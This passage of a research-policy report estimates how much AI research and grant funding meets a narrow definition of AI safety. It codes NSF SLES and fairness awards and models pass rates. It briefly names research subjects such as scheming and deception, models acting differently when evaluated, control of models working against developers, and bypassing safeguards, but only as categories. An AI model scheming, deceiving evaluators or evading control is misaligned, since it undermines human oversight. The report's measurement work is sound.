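Because ETO defined safety broadly, the prominent, fast-growing clusters it found included algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning, data poisoning (tampering with the examples a system learns from), and detecting inputs unlike the training data. The ten companies with the most safety articles include Robert Bosch, a German company that makes car parts, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Bosch is also a leading publisher on autonomous vehicles, so some of its safety articles are probably about self-driving cars.

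### A narrower rule at three conferences

The makers of the 2026 conference tracker collected 55,794 papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

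- AI safety, meaning frontier systems and misalignment (AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend)
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

ETO would count much of the second and third classes as safety research. The tracker's makers keep that work separate from safety, so a paper on explaining a bank's credit decisions no longer counts toward the safety total. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research.

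| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The tracker's rule is narrower than ETO's but finds a larger share of safety papers because the tracker also covers 2025 and 2026, which ETO's estimates don't. Three-quarters of its safety papers are from those two years. For 2019 to 2024, the tracker's share is 1.9% and ETO's is just under 3%. The pools of papers also differ. ETO's two million articles include a great deal of routine applied work, such as software for reading scans, and little of that appears at these conferences. ETO's share might be much higher if its rule were run on the conference papers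 alone.

The tracker's makers published their full instructions to the model and its reasoning on each safety paper, so an outsider can look up a classification and dispute it. However, their write-up gives no precision or recall figures. It also omits the sizes of the reliability and fairness classes, which would show how much the narrower rule removes. They say they revised the instructions until the classification seemed fair by their criteria, and that the boundary between safety and neighbouring areas is inherently fuzzy.

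Checking the classifier's accuracy would take fairly little work. Someone could read 200 of the papers classified as safety research to estimate precision. Recall is harder to estimate because any missed papers are scattered among 53,466 others. If a reader checked 400 of those at random and found no safety research, there could still be about 490 missed papers, a fifth of the number now classified as safety research. It would be better to focus the search on the reliability and fairness classes, where borderline papers are most likely to have ended up.

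### What is in the narrow class

The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects. Interpretability has the most papers (657), followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Safeguards have 199 papers, and scalable oversight, research on supervising systems whose work people can't easily check, has 164.

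A narrower rule therefore doesn't remove robustness from the safety class. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject in that class from 2020 to 2022, but the whole class had only 105 papers in those years. Attacks on image classifiers were a crowded research area at the time, so the model almost certainly put most of that work in the reliability class. A paper on altered photographs and a paper on disguised requests to a chatbot might use similar mathematics and still end up in different classes.

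Subjects that name a route to severe harm have far fewer papers. There are 55 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, 9 on control (limiting the damage from a model that works against its developers) and 3 on biological risk, which together make up 4% of the class. Many papers on interpretability or alignment may also help to prevent severe harm, but their subject alone doesn't establish this. The tracker's safety class is closer to the object-of-study criterion's system condition than to its path condition.

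Its makers considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They decided against it because they had found language models poor at judging this and human judgements sometimes contradictory. They acknowledge that without such a score, the class can include narrow papers only vaguely relevant to realistic dangers. They had the model rate, on a seven-point scale, how centrally each paper addresses safety, but a paper can be entirely about safety and concern a minor harm.

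*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* used Anthropic's models to score papers for novelty, applicability and computing needs, and advises readers not to put much stock in the scores. It switched from the larger Opus 4.6 to the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 partway through, once the number of papers became clear, and Sonnet handled about 70% of them. Unless both models scored some of the same papers, a difference in scores between two groups of papers could come from the models rather than the papers.

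These warnings matter most for the path condition. An abstract often states which system a paper studies, but it seldom contains the facts a model needs to judge whether a harm is plausible and severe.

### How much of the growth is real

According to the tracker, the safety share grew about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026. Because 2019 had only nine safety papers, classifying a few papers differently would change that figure a lot. The increase to 2026 was 13-fold from 2021 and about fivefold from 2023.

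A constant error rate can't explain the increase in flagged papers. In 2019 the model flagged nine of 2,701 papers as safety papers, so it wrongly flagged at most 0.3%. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers it flagged in 2026 would be errors. But the error rate may have risen, because so many ordinary papers now discuss language models, refusals and human feedback. If the model wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary papers in 2026, about 340 of the 999 would be errors.

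The definition could also produce growth by itself. Suppose researchers publish 100 robustness papers every year. In 2021, five of them test language models and 95 test image classifiers. By 2026, 60 test language models and 40 test image classifiers. Counting only the language model papers would give a 12-fold increase, although robustness research hasn't grown. The increase is real in one sense, because more people are studying the systems that could cause severe harm, but it isn't evidence that more researchers have become concerned about safety.

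ETO's count of articles on large language models grew by 886%, or nearly tenfold, between 2019 and 2024. At that rate, the tracker's nine safety papers from 2019 would have become about 89 in 2024, but the model found 370. The spread of language models therefore probably accounts for a good part of the growth in safety papers, but not all of it. The comparison is rough, since ETO's count covers far more than three conferences.

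Staff numbers also suggest real growth. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 620 full-time researchers worked on technical AI safety in 2025, while an earlier model had predicted 484. But most of the tracker's papers have no link to the safety organisations or funders on its makers' list. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of safety papers with a link rose from 5 to 150, and the number without one rose from 4 to 804. The 2026 figures cover only the 954 papers whose full text the makers could retrieve.

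Those 804 could come from researchers who have taken up safety or from researchers who have only switched to language models. To tell the two apart, an analyst could replace every model name in the abstracts with "the system" and run the classifier again. Papers that drop out of the class were in it because of the system they study.

ETO's *Documentation* for its add-on to OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, describes a file that marks whether each article is relevant to AI safety and, separately, to large language models. For the language-model mark, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarises the title and abstract in one sentence and then classifies the summary. Counting the articles with both marks would give a rough total for safety research on general-purpose systems, and the articles with only the safety mark would show how much a rule limited to such systems would exclude. Errors in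 either classifier would affect the total, and the count would not include any test of harm.

### From papers to grants

These results apply only partly to grants, because award abstracts describe work that hasn't been done yet. By the time a team writes a paper, it knows which model it tested and usually says so. In a 2022 award abstract, a team might propose to study "deep learning systems" and not choose one until 2024. Software that sorts awards by system therefore has less information than it would with papers, and should put more awards in the "cannot tell" class.

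Research plans can also change after an award is made. A team might have won an award in 2021 to protect image classifiers from altered pictures, then spent the last year of funding on ways to get past a chatbot's refusals. The narrower rule would count the resulting paper as safety research but not the award. If many teams do this, safety's share of papers will rise well before its share of awards, and an agency that relies on old award abstracts will underestimate how much safety research it has funded.

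The number of papers is a poor measure of funding. If two of ten equal awards are for safety, and each safety award leads to two papers while each of the others leads to six, safety gets 20% of the money but produces 4 of the 52 papers, or 8%. Many papers also have no government grant. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the tracker's safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, is acknowledged in 120. Safety's 8.3% share of papers for 2026 therefore can't be used as an estimate of its share of a public agency's AI budget.

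Acknowledgements could link grants to the papers they funded. The tracker's makers searched the first pages and acknowledgements of the safety papers for the names on their list, then had a language model check whether each match was an affiliation, a thank-you or a passing mention. They estimate that they missed about 10% of the affiliations. An analyst could use the same method to find award numbers, then compare the work proposed in a grant abstract with what the team published.

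The software would also need retraining. ETO's rules draw on the journal or conference where an article appeared, which an award doesn't have. ETO also tells readers that an article is less likely to be safety research if it stresses gains on benchmarks, but an award abstract has no results to report. Dunham and colleagues thought they needed to retest their AI classifier when they moved it from one collection of papers to another, and moving from papers to awards is a larger change.

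A model that assigned research topics to proposals for experiments at X-ray and neutron facilities had a precision of 56%, and its developers advised against using it without human oversight. The proposals requested machine time and the topics were broader than AI safety, so the figure doesn't predict how well software would classify AI awards. An analyst would have to measure that on award abstracts that people had already labelled, including enough awards outside AI safety to show how often the software flags one by mistake.

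## Reading awards one at a time

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) programme is a good place to try the object-of-study criterion on real awards, because an analyst using the topic criterion would count all of its funding as AI safety. The awards are also easy to find, since applicants had to begin their titles with "SLES:".

### What the programme asked for

NSF published its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in February 2023. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two fiscal years on about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could ask for up to $800,000 and larger ones for up to $1.5 million. NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy and its close collaborator, the foundation Good Ventures.

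The call defines a learning-enabled system as one with machine learning components. A delivery drone, a hospital's diagnostic software and a bank's fraud detector qualify. So do "foundational learning-based systems" that people may later apply in many domains, a description that fits large language models. Research on general-purpose AI is therefore eligible but not required. The call mentions high-stakes settings but sets no minimum size of harm.

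NSF also excluded projects that apply machine learning without studying its safety, projects in which safety improves only because accuracy does, and research on securing systems against adversaries. The last exclusion would probably have ruled out the invented refusals award, because a user who disguises a request for a nerve agent is an adversary. The programme therefore left out much of the research on misuse, but it covered accidents and systems that pursue the wrong goal. One of the failures it lists is a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what many people fear from advanced AI.

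Applicants had to state precisely what safety would mean for the whole system and plan how to demonstrate it. The larger projects had to include experiments on a real system. Safety is much easier to define for a car, which should not hit anything, than for a chatbot. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop for the programme's researchers, also says that safety is less well defined for chatbots and depends more on context. It describes SLES as a programme on autonomous systems and says that most SLES researchers come from control theory, formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) or cyber-physical systems (computers that run machinery). The ASSET Center, which hosted the workshop, said in its announcement, *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, that participants would discuss AI safety as machine learning researchers study it, in order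 to broaden the scope of SLES.

In 2023 NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for NSF to pass on to researchers through the programme, and filed it under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". An analyst who adds Open Philanthropy's safety grants to NSF's will count some money twice. An analyst who relies on that label will also count all $5 million as research on advanced AI, whatever the researchers studied. NSF has since archived the programme, which had only two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024.

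### Eight awards

The table below applies the test to eight SLES awards, three of which were made after the first round. The coding is original to this report. An award passes only if it meets both conditions. Severe harm means harm that meets California's single-incident threshold (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage).

| Award | Test system | Target system | Path to harm | Verdict | Confidence |
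|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed tubes for safe learning (Illinois, South Carolina) | Electric cars and quadrotors | Self-driving cars and aircraft | Crash | Fails | High |
| Offline design and online adaptation (Pennsylvania, Berkeley) | Four-legged robot | Learning-enabled systems in general | Robot fails on rough ground | Fails | Medium |
| Qualitative and quantitative safety assessment (Nebraska, Augusta) | Small autonomous cars | Vehicles, robots, factories | Collision | Fails | High |
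| Whitebox testing in near-collision traffic (Purdue) | Simulated and real vehicles | Self-driving cars, delivery drones | Collision | Fails | High |
| Interacting model-based and model-free learning (Cornell, Georgia Tech) | Not stated | Autonomous systems with physical bodies | Not stated | Fails | Medium |
| Safe foundation models (Illinois) | Open-source language models | Language models in general | False medical advice or news | Fails on harm | Medium |
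| Safety constraints in sequential generation (UCLA, Illinois) | Not stated | Probably language models | Unexpected failures, bias | Cannot tell | Low |
| Theory of generative AI safety (Harvard) | Not stated | Generative AI such as ChatGPT | System strays from intended behaviour | Cannot tell | Low |

None of the eight clearly passes. Five fail because the systems are narrow, one fails because of the size of the harm, and two don't give enough information.

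The collision awards are the easiest to code. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* names both the hazard (collisions with other vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians) and the testbed (F1Tenth, a set of small autonomous cars with a matching simulator). CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles* is just as specific about its plan to write software that searches for traffic scenarios in which a vehicle crashes, finds the module responsible and repairs it.

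One car almost certainly couldn't cause severe harm by the Californian standard, but Alur and colleagues point out that a fleet with the same fault would do much more harm than one bad driver. If a faulty update made thousands of cars misread the same road sign on the same morning, someone might call that a single incident. This doesn't affect the verdict, because the cars would still fail the system condition.

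The award on "guaranteed tubes" is named for regions around a planned route that a vehicle provably won't leave. According to Tucker, who reported on the project for the University of Illinois, its design switches control between a high-performance learned component and a more reliable one. The team hoped to test it on electric cars and quadrotors by the third year, and suggested that it could also help health care and power infrastructure. Some language model research uses a similar idea, in which a weaker but trusted model checks or replaces a stronger one. The project's results may one day help researchers understand language models, but the team doesn't claim this, so the target system remains a vehicle.

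Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, describes the Pennsylvania project on offline design. Its researchers want a robot to recognise situations it wasn't trained for, balance caution against learning more, and use what it learns in the next design. They plan to test this on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue scenario, and say that the methods should apply to a wide range of learning-enabled systems. That claim is too general for an annotator to accept as a target, but it does lower confidence in the verdict, since a method for noticing unfamiliar situations could plausibly work on other systems.

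The safe foundation models award shows how much can depend on the definition of harm. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reports that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois received $800,000 to measure and reduce false and inconsistent answers from language models. Their measures draw on optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. They plan to fine-tune open-source models and to use repeated prompting to improve closed ones, which outsiders can't retrain. The systems they study are clearly general-purpose.

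The harms they name are an incorrect diagnosis after a false answer to a patient, and misinformation after inconsistent news articles. Each would usually affect people one at a time. But if one model answered 20 million medical questions a year and one answer in 200,000 led to a death, the model would cause 100 deaths a year. Although the award still fails California's single-incident rule, it would pass the rule for diffuse harm described earlier, because the loss per person is large and a single system causes all of it.

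The same award includes a component called "Alignment Safety". Here alignment means matching answers to the user's objectives, particularly by avoiding false or misleading answers, rather than keeping a capable system from pursuing unintended aims. A keyword search for "alignment" would count the award because of a word that has little to do with what it funds.

The two unclear awards are the most likely to pass. NSF's summary of the Harvard project mentions "sustainable checks and fail-safes" for technologies like ChatGPT, and its title refers to both the near and the long term. The project meets the system condition, but the summary doesn't name any harm. The summary of the UCLA and Illinois project mentions mission-critical situations, bias, discrimination and human values, but no particular kind of system. "Sequential generation" in its title probably refers to models that produce text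 one piece at a time. If so, the project studies general-purpose AI, though the summary doesn't explain how a failure would lead to severe harm.

### The first round as a whole

NSF published a short summary of all 11 projects from 2023, so a reader can classify the whole round, not only the most publicized awards. University news articles fill some of the gaps.

| Systems studied | Projects | Both conditions required | Either condition enough |
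|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, in one case with home robots | 4 | Fail | Pass only if a fleet-wide fault counts as one incident |
| Other robots | 2 | Fail | Fail |
| Electric power systems | 1 | Fails | Passes |
| Generative AI | 2 | Cannot tell | Pass |
| No system named | 2 | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Total that could pass | 11 | 0 to 4 | 3 to 9 |

Between 0% and 36% of the projects pass if both conditions are required, and between 27% and 82% pass if either is enough. The difference comes mostly from projects on cars and the power grid, where AI failures can kill people but the systems do one kind of job.

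The power project, at Virginia Tech and Berkeley, is a real version of the grid example discussed earlier. Its researchers will stress-test learning-enabled systems against rare or unexpected events. An analyst who puts grid control on a list of exceptions would add one project from this round. The two projects without a named system are about detecting data unlike the training data (Wisconsin) and safety guarantees for reinforcement learning (Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State). Both could apply to language models or robots.

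NSF's announcement doesn't give amounts for individual projects, but the call's rules allow an estimate of the dollar share. The average project received about $990,000. If all the awards were that size, the four unclear ones would total about $4 million, or 36% of the money. Since no award could exceed $1.5 million, those four received at most $6 million, or 55%. The share of the money that meets both conditions is therefore between 0% and 55%.

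Adding up only the amounts that are easy to find would give a very different and misleading picture of the programme. Zhao and Zhang's $800,000 and Augusta University's $270,913 total about $1.07 million, three-quarters of it for research on language models. But Augusta's figure covers only its own part of a joint project. GrantEngine, a commercial listing of grants, has an entry with the same description of the small cars and a ceiling of $400,000, which is probably a partner's part. If so, including it lowers the share for language models to 54%.

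Extra reading helped more than careful thought about the summaries. NSF's summary of the Pennsylvania project on safe reinforcement learning describes a framework with mathematical and empirical guarantees, which could concern almost anything. Mallon reports that the team will teach a robot to cook pasta and set a table in a mock kitchen. The summary of the project with the four-legged robot is no clearer. An annotator with only NSF's summaries would have put both projects in the "cannot tell" class, making six unclear projects instead of four. Both turned out to fail. Two cases aren't enough to show that unclear awards usually fail, but they are a reason not to assume that such awards usually pass.

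News articles can also mislead. Both of Mallon's articles open with ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Adobe's Firefly, and mention university guidelines on AI writing tools, before getting to the robots. A classifier that read only the opening paragraphs would probably label the projects as chatbot research.

### An abstract that repeats the call

The award to Cornell and Georgia Tech is the hardest of the eight to code from its abstract, which appears on the website of CPS-VO, an online community for researchers on cyber-physical systems. Much of the text in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* comes from NSF's call:

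| NSF's call | The award's abstract |
|---|---|
| "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities" | "rapidly increasing in size, acquiring new capabilities" |
| "deployed in high-stakes settings" | "deployed in complex operating environments" |
| "unprecedented conditions in high-stakes operating environments" | "unprecedented conditions in complex operating environments" |
| "monitoring them for anomalous and unsafe behavior" | The same idea, four times |

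One sentence, about the limits of fixed test sets, shares 28 consecutive words with the call for proposals. The abstract's first sentence could easily introduce a project on frontier language models, the best-known systems to have grown in size and gained capabilities.

The rest of the abstract suggests otherwise. The project uses control theory, multi-agent autonomy and formal methods, and is intended to support future autonomous systems "with embodied intelligence", meaning AI with a physical body. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, a poster by Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025), lists a monitoring strategy and a learning method guaranteed to settle within a preset time, a typical aim in control theory. Here, a "model-based" method uses a mathematical description of how a system behaves, while a "model-free" one learns directly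 from experience. Neither term refers to a language model, though a careless search for "model" might suggest it.

Reviewers judge whether a proposal fits the call, so applicants have good reason to echo its words, and the researchers may not have meant to mislead anyone. The abstract keeps the call's phrases about size and capabilities but twice replaces "high-stakes" with "complex". An annotator looking for a path to severe harm would therefore find less evidence of one in the abstract than in the call.

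An analyst could compare each abstract with its call automatically and ignore any run of, say, eight or more shared words. That would remove most of the sentence about test sets, but not "increasing in size", because the grammar changed, or short phrases such as "robust to extreme events". A simpler method is for the annotator to cross out every sentence that could appear unchanged in any other award from the same programme, including the standard closing sentence about NSF's "statutory mission", and then answer the six questions from what is left.

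Not every team copies. The Purdue and Augusta abstracts describe their problems in their own words, and Deep-REAL's page on its driving project, *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*, mentions hardware faults and an operating system that may deliver decisions too late. But if software did the classifying, copying in even one abstract in three would matter, because the copied phrases are the same each time and would push all those awards towards the same class.

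### Awards on fairness

From 2019 NSF also ran a programme with Amazon called Fairness in Artificial Intelligence, to which each planned to contribute about $10 million. An analyst using the topic criterion would count the whole programme. The next four awards come from different parts of it. The coding is again this report's own and relies mainly on the awards' titles and stated aims.

| Award | Test system | Target system | Path to harm | Verdict | Confidence |
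|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifying and Mitigating Disparities in Language Technologies (Carnegie Mellon) | Language-processing software | The same | Worse service for speakers of some languages and dialects | Fails on harm | Medium |
| A Human-Centered Approach to Developing Accessible and Reliable Machine Translation (Maryland) | Translation software | The same | A patient misunderstands advice | Fails | High |
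| An Interpretable AI Framework for Care of Critically Ill Patients (Duke) | Models fitted to hospital data | Tools for treatment decisions | Wrong treatment for a patient | Fails | High |
| Using AI to Increase Fairness by Improving Access to Justice (Pittsburgh) | Software that summarises legal decisions | The same | None: the AI is the remedy | Fails | High |

Most of the fairness awards fail because they concern harms to one person at a time, whereas most SLES projects fail because they study systems that are too narrow. Loosening the system condition would bring in several SLES projects, but it would not be enough to bring in the Carnegie Mellon award, whose systems are used by millions of people. Dropping the words "single incident" might bring that award in.

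The Pittsburgh award wouldn't count under a careful version of the topic criterion either. It uses AI to make the legal system fairer, whereas fairness research, as the Federation of American Scientists used the term, tries to make the AI itself less biased. The title contains both "AI" and "fairness", so a keyword search can't distinguish the two.

These awards date from before ChatGPT, when translation usually meant a dedicated program. Many people now translate with general-purpose models, so a similar proposal in 2026 could easily meet the system condition. The path to harm would still be a misunderstood instruction from a doctor. Such an award is a useful test of the rule that the conditions must connect, because better technology changes whether it meets the system condition but not how the harm would happen.

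An analyst can't estimate the programme's pass rate from four awards chosen for variety. That would require a random sample, or all the awards, which are few enough to read in a day.

### Language models and the wording of abstracts

Since 2023, many applicants have used language models to help them write, and these models tend to produce fluent, general prose. If more abstracts sound alike, it might become harder to tell which systems they are about.

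Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted how often 68 words and phrases that language models overuse appear in 221,425 abstracts of projects funded by NSF, the NIH and UK Research and Innovation, the main British public research funder. At NSF the rate rose 51.9% after ChatGPT's release, from 274.7 to 417.1 per 100,000 words. For 400-word abstracts, that is roughly one extra use in every two abstracts. Average length and sentence structure hardly changed.

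Naser estimates that between 4% and 8.4% of NSF's recent abstracts contain more of these words than differences in human style would explain. He treats that as a lower bound on the share written with substantial help from a language model. The computing directorate, which funds most of the awards relevant here, had one of the largest increases. The rate at NSF then fell well below its peak in 2026. Naser lists several possible causes, including newer models that avoid the marker words, researchers who have learned to delete them, and possibly incomplete recent data, so the rate can fall while use of the models keeps rising.

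Language models may overuse words that are also search terms, and "robust" is a plausible example. If models put phrases such as "a robust framework" into abstracts on every subject, a keyword count of robustness research will rise even if no more people are studying robustness. An analyst could check this by counting "robust" in geology or chemistry abstracts over the same years. If the word becomes more common there too, the increase in AI abstracts is at least partly a matter of style.

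Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied whether proposals have become more alike. They used confidential proposals, including unsuccessful ones, that two large American universities had sent to NSF and the NIH, as well as the abstracts of all public awards from 2021 to 2025. To estimate how much of each abstract a language model had changed, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021 and compared the vocabulary of the two versions. Abstracts from 2023 to 2025 fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of a language model and one in which a model had changed about 10% to 15% of the sentences.

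They then used software that, like word2vec, turns text into numbers, calculated how far each abstract was from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year, and converted these distances into percentile ranks. Proposals with high use of language models (the 75th percentile) ranked about five points lower at NSF and four points lower at the NIH than those with low use (the 25th percentile). They compared proposals by the same researcher, so the difference doesn't arise only because less original people use ChatGPT. They don't claim that the models caused the drop.

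For an annotator, the most useful finding comes from a check Qian and colleagues ran on the method. The average distance for the rewritten 2021 abstracts was almost the same as for the originals. Rewriting alone therefore doesn't seem to make projects look more alike to this kind of software, and Qian and colleagues think the ideas themselves have moved closer together. Software that classifies abstracts by general subject should work reasonably well on machine-polished text.

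The object-of-study criterion may be more fragile, because it depends on small details. Suppose a 2021 abstract says a team will test its method on "a 1.5-billion-parameter text generator", and a language model changes this to "state-of-the-art AI systems". The subject is nearly the same, so the distance measure may barely change, but the annotator can no longer identify the test system. Qian and colleagues didn't test for this, but a small study could. One person would code 100 old abstracts, and a second would code the rewritten versions without seeing the originals. If eight awards go from a clear verdict to "cannot tell" and none go the other way, rewriting has made classification harder, even if the average subject is unchanged.

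Language models could also lead more applicants to copy the wording of calls. An applicant who pastes the call into a chatbot and asks it to improve the fit will probably get some of the call's phrases back. But a researcher who pastes in a detailed plan might get a clearer abstract, so the effect could go either way. Qian and colleagues found no significant link between use of language models and success at NSF, so there is no demonstrated advantage to either habit there. At the NIH, moving from low to high use was associated with a success rate about four percentage points higher.

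### Calls that settle part of the question in advance

Funders can make an annotator's job easier by deciding which systems or risks a call covers. The UK's AI Security Institute has done this more in some programmes than in others.

The AI Security Institute's Systemic AI Safety Grants, announced at the Seoul AI Summit in 2024, limit the kind of risk that projects study but not the kind of system. According to the institute's *Grants*, the programme covers how AI systems interact with their social, economic and technical surroundings, such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. That focus makes a path to severe harm more likely. But a project on how trading programs react to one another could fit the call and still fail the test when both conditions are required, because a trading program does only one job. The institute reports that it selected 20 projects, but the page doesn't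 give their titles or abstracts, so readers can't tell from it how many study frontier systems.

The institute's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on AI safety and security. It accepts work on attacks and misuse, which SLES excluded, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The invented refusals award would fit well. But the fund also accepts other topics relevant to secure AI, so an annotator can't assume that every award passes. Shortlisted applicants revise their applications with a sponsor from the institute, which probably makes their plans clearer but also makes them likely to use the institute's vocabulary, even if no applicant copies the call.

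The institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners that include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The project aims to keep advanced AI systems under human control and acting as people intend, so its call for proposals nearly determines both the target system and the harm. The call leaves the test system open. It invites work from fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, where a team may prove a theorem or run an experiment on people without using any AI system. Many of these awards would therefore count only if the analyst classifies them by target system.

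The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, has the narrowest call of the group. It announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million, mainly to develop ways to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Such a call determines the system and the path almost by definition, but not which model a university team tests. A team may develop its test on an open-weight model far below the frontier because that is cheaper and easier to repeat. The award would pass if the analyst accepts any general-purpose system, but would need a closer look if the analyst requires a frontier-scale one.

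Published titles would resolve many of these doubts. Schmidt Sciences, a private funder, lists projects in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, and several of the titles name the system studied, so a reader can classify those projects from the title alone. One project studies "Hawthorne effects" in large reasoning models, which are language models trained to reason at length before answering. The term comes from studies of factory workers who behaved differently when researchers watched them, so the project is probably about evaluation awareness. Another examines whether monitoring a model's written reasoning will significantly improve safety.

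The harm is even harder to see. "Safely Confident Reasoning" could be about a model that gives dangerous advice with too much certainty, or about one that is overconfident in arithmetic. The list also includes a project on robots that use written reasoning, which might suit a programme like SLES just as well. To code it, an annotator has to find out whether a general-purpose model controls the robot and what the robot could do if it went wrong.

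## How robustness and fairness totals change

An analyst who already has topic totals can recount them under the object-of-study criterion without starting again. The new share of funding is the sum, over the topics, of each topic's share multiplied by its pass rate:

new share = Σ (topic's share × topic's pass rate)

The shares can come from the hand-sorted sample of the Federation of American Scientists, which put robustness at about 6% of the AI money from NSF's computing directorate, and interpretability and fairness at about 2% each. The pass rates are unknown. Suppose that 20% of the robustness money meets the criterion, along with 30% of the interpretability money and 10% of the fairness money:

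(6% × 0.20) + (2% × 0.30) + (2% × 0.10) = 1.2% + 0.6% + 0.2% = 2.0%

Of every $100 million spent on AI research, $10 million goes to the three topics, and $2 million of that passes. These totals exclude privacy because its share changed too much over the five years to give a stable figure.

The robustness pass rate affects the total most. Raising it by ten points adds 0.6 points to the total, while the same change for fairness adds only 0.2. An analyst with time to read only a few awards should therefore read robustness awards.

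The pass rates have to be measured by money, not by number of awards, because the topic shares are measured by money. Suppose two of ten robustness awards pass and are worth $1.2 million each, while the other eight are worth $400,000 each. The pass rate is 20% by number but 43% by money, and using 20% would roughly halve the robustness total.

The formula also misses awards outside the three topics. A project that trains language models to follow instructions safely might be sorted under "capabilities". To include such projects, the analyst adds a term for the other 90% of the money. If just 1% of that money passes, the total rises from 2.0% to 2.9%, which is more than any change in the fairness pass rate could add.

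### Low and high cases

The coded awards give a rough idea of how far the pass rates could move. In the first SLES round, none of the 11 projects clearly passed and four were unclear, so between 0% and 36% passed. None of the four fairness awards passed, but the one on language technologies might if harm spread over many people counts as severe, which would raise the pass rate to one in four. There is no similar set of interpretability awards, so the pass rates of 10% and 50% below are guesses.

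| Topic | Share of AI funds | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6% | 0% pass: 0.0% | 20% pass: 1.2% | 36% pass: 2.2% |
| Interpretability | 2% | 10% pass: 0.2% | 30% pass: 0.6% | 50% pass: 1.0% |
| Fairness | 2% | 0% pass: 0.0% | 10% pass: 0.2% | 25% pass: 0.5% |
| Total | 10% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The high total is about 18 times the low one. Even in the high case, though, nearly two-thirds of the topic total disappears.

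The coded awards are not enough to settle which case is right. Even if they were a random sample, four passes out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 69%, and no passes out of four with a rate as high as 60%. They also aren't a random sample. The SLES pass rate is probably biased downward because SLES excluded research on adversaries, which the Federation of American Scientists counted as robustness, and attracted mostly people who work on vehicles and robots. It is probably also biased upward because SLES asked applicants to define safety precisely, and because its awards date from 2023 or later, when far more teams were studying language models than in 2018 to 2022.

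The Federation of American Scientists' published list of 500 grants would give a better estimate because it is a random sample of the right population. If half of the grants concern AI, about 15 are robustness awards, which someone could code in an afternoon. If three of the 15 passed, the range for the true share would still be 4% to 48%.

The closest thing to a measured pass rate comes from conference papers. Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, with a narrow safety class for work on highly capable systems. It counts robustness work as safety if it concerns language models or agents, but as reliability if it concerns narrow vision models. Silva compared the results with the broader classification in Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which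 treats robustness and explainability as safety.

Silva's narrow class included 27.3% of papers in the broad safety group (which includes robustness), 19.2% of explainability papers and 4.7% of ethics papers. If the same percentages of funding passed, the three groups would contribute 1.6%, 0.4% and 0.1% of AI funds, for a total of 2.1%, almost the same as the middle case.

The agreement is partly luck, and 2.1% is probably too high for the awards of 2018 to 2022. The broad safety group contains work on alignment as well as robustness, and alignment papers pass much more easily. About 85% of the papers in Silva's safety class are from 2024 and 2025. The class also has no strict test of harm, and only 28 of its 2,182 papers are mainly about controlling models, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. However, it includes some interpretability research on toy models, which an analyst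 who looks only at test systems would reject.

### Robustness and fairness under each rule

The choice of rule affects the two topics differently because they contain different kinds of awards. Suppose a funder has made 100 robustness awards and 100 fairness awards, all the same size:

| Kind of award | Robustness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests a general-purpose system; severe harm in a single incident | 8 | 2 |
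| Tests a small system, with a credible general-purpose target; severe harm in a single incident | 12 | 1 |
| General-purpose system; harm is severe only if spread-out harm counts | 3 | 7 |
| General-purpose system; no severe harm | 7 | 15 |
| Narrow system; severe harm in a single incident | 20 | 0 |
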